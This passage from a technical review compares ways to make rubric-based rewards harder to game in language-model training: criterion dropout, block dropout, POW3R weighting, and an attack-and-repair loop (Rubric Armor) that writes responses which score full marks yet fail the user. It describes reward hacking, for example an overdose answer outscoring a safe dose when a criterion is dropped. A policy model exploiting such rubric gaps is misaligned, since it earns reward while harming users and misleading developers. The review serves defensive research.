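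The medical gains may also be noise. Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated only one of the settings in the table, 50% dropout with the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine. The first run scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, which is no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest policy in science are less likely to be noise.

A refinement of criterion dropout drops similarly worded criteria together. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes all three only one time in eight, so the shortcut usually still earns reward. Dropping them as a block removes all three half the time. In the published comparisons, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. But in the one setting with two runs of each, the block dropout runs scored 25.1 and 25.9, which fell between the scores of the two ordinary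 dropout runs.

The researchers also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ. It scored 27.0, slightly below the ordinary sum's 28.2. Yazdani and colleagues had found POW3R slightly better than the sum when they compared it with their own method, RRT, but they measured success on the same kind of rubric that the policies had trained on. Concentrating the reward on fewer criteria may raise rubric scores but worsen performance on other measures.

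Random dropout is a problem for expert questions because the most important requirement is often a single criterion, which dropout can remove. With the full rubric, a strict judge gives 9 points to the terse response with the safe dose and 7 to the overdose response. On training steps that drop only the dose criterion, the safe response gets 4 points and the overdose response still gets 7. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention that a developer could exempt essential criteria from dropout, but they haven't tried it.

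### Attacking the rubric first

A developer can also look for a rubric's weak points before training starts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this with a loop of attacks and repairs:

1. A model writes a response that should meet every criterion and still fail the user, and names the defect.
2. The judge marks the response. The attack continues only if it gets full marks.
3. A second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.
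4. Another model changes the rubric to catch the defect. The change stands only if the bad response now fails a criterion and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact.

The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only for Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a criterion. On the bicarbonate question, the attacker might find the response that advises against further blood tests.

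Across nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for rubrics refined with the method of *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad response. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

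Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 general chat questions and tested them on the hard subset of HealthBench, using their own variant of its scoring.

| Rubrics in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 25.2 | 28.9 | 35.3 |
| Written from the question alone | 25.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 |
| Refined as in *Chasing the Tail* | 26.1 | 30.0 | 36.9 |
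| Attacked and repaired | 27.2 | 32.2 | 37.9 |

Repaired rubrics improve scores by only 1.8 to 2.6 points over plain rubrics, but the gains appear with all three policies and in a field that the training questions didn't target. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics also scored highest on both general tests that adjust for length or style, so longer answers probably don't explain the improvement. Yang, Zhang and colleagues rightly call this evidence against reward hacking indirect, since they didn't track whether the policies' quality peaked and then fell during training.

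In this system, one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the rubrics, attacked them, confirmed the defects and made the repairs, all without being given an expert's answer. If it lacks the knowledge that correcting acidosis too quickly is dangerous, it will neither write the overdose response as an attack nor identify it as a failure. The obvious place to use the expert's answer is the third step, where the second judge could check each suspected defect against it, but none of these studies has tried that.
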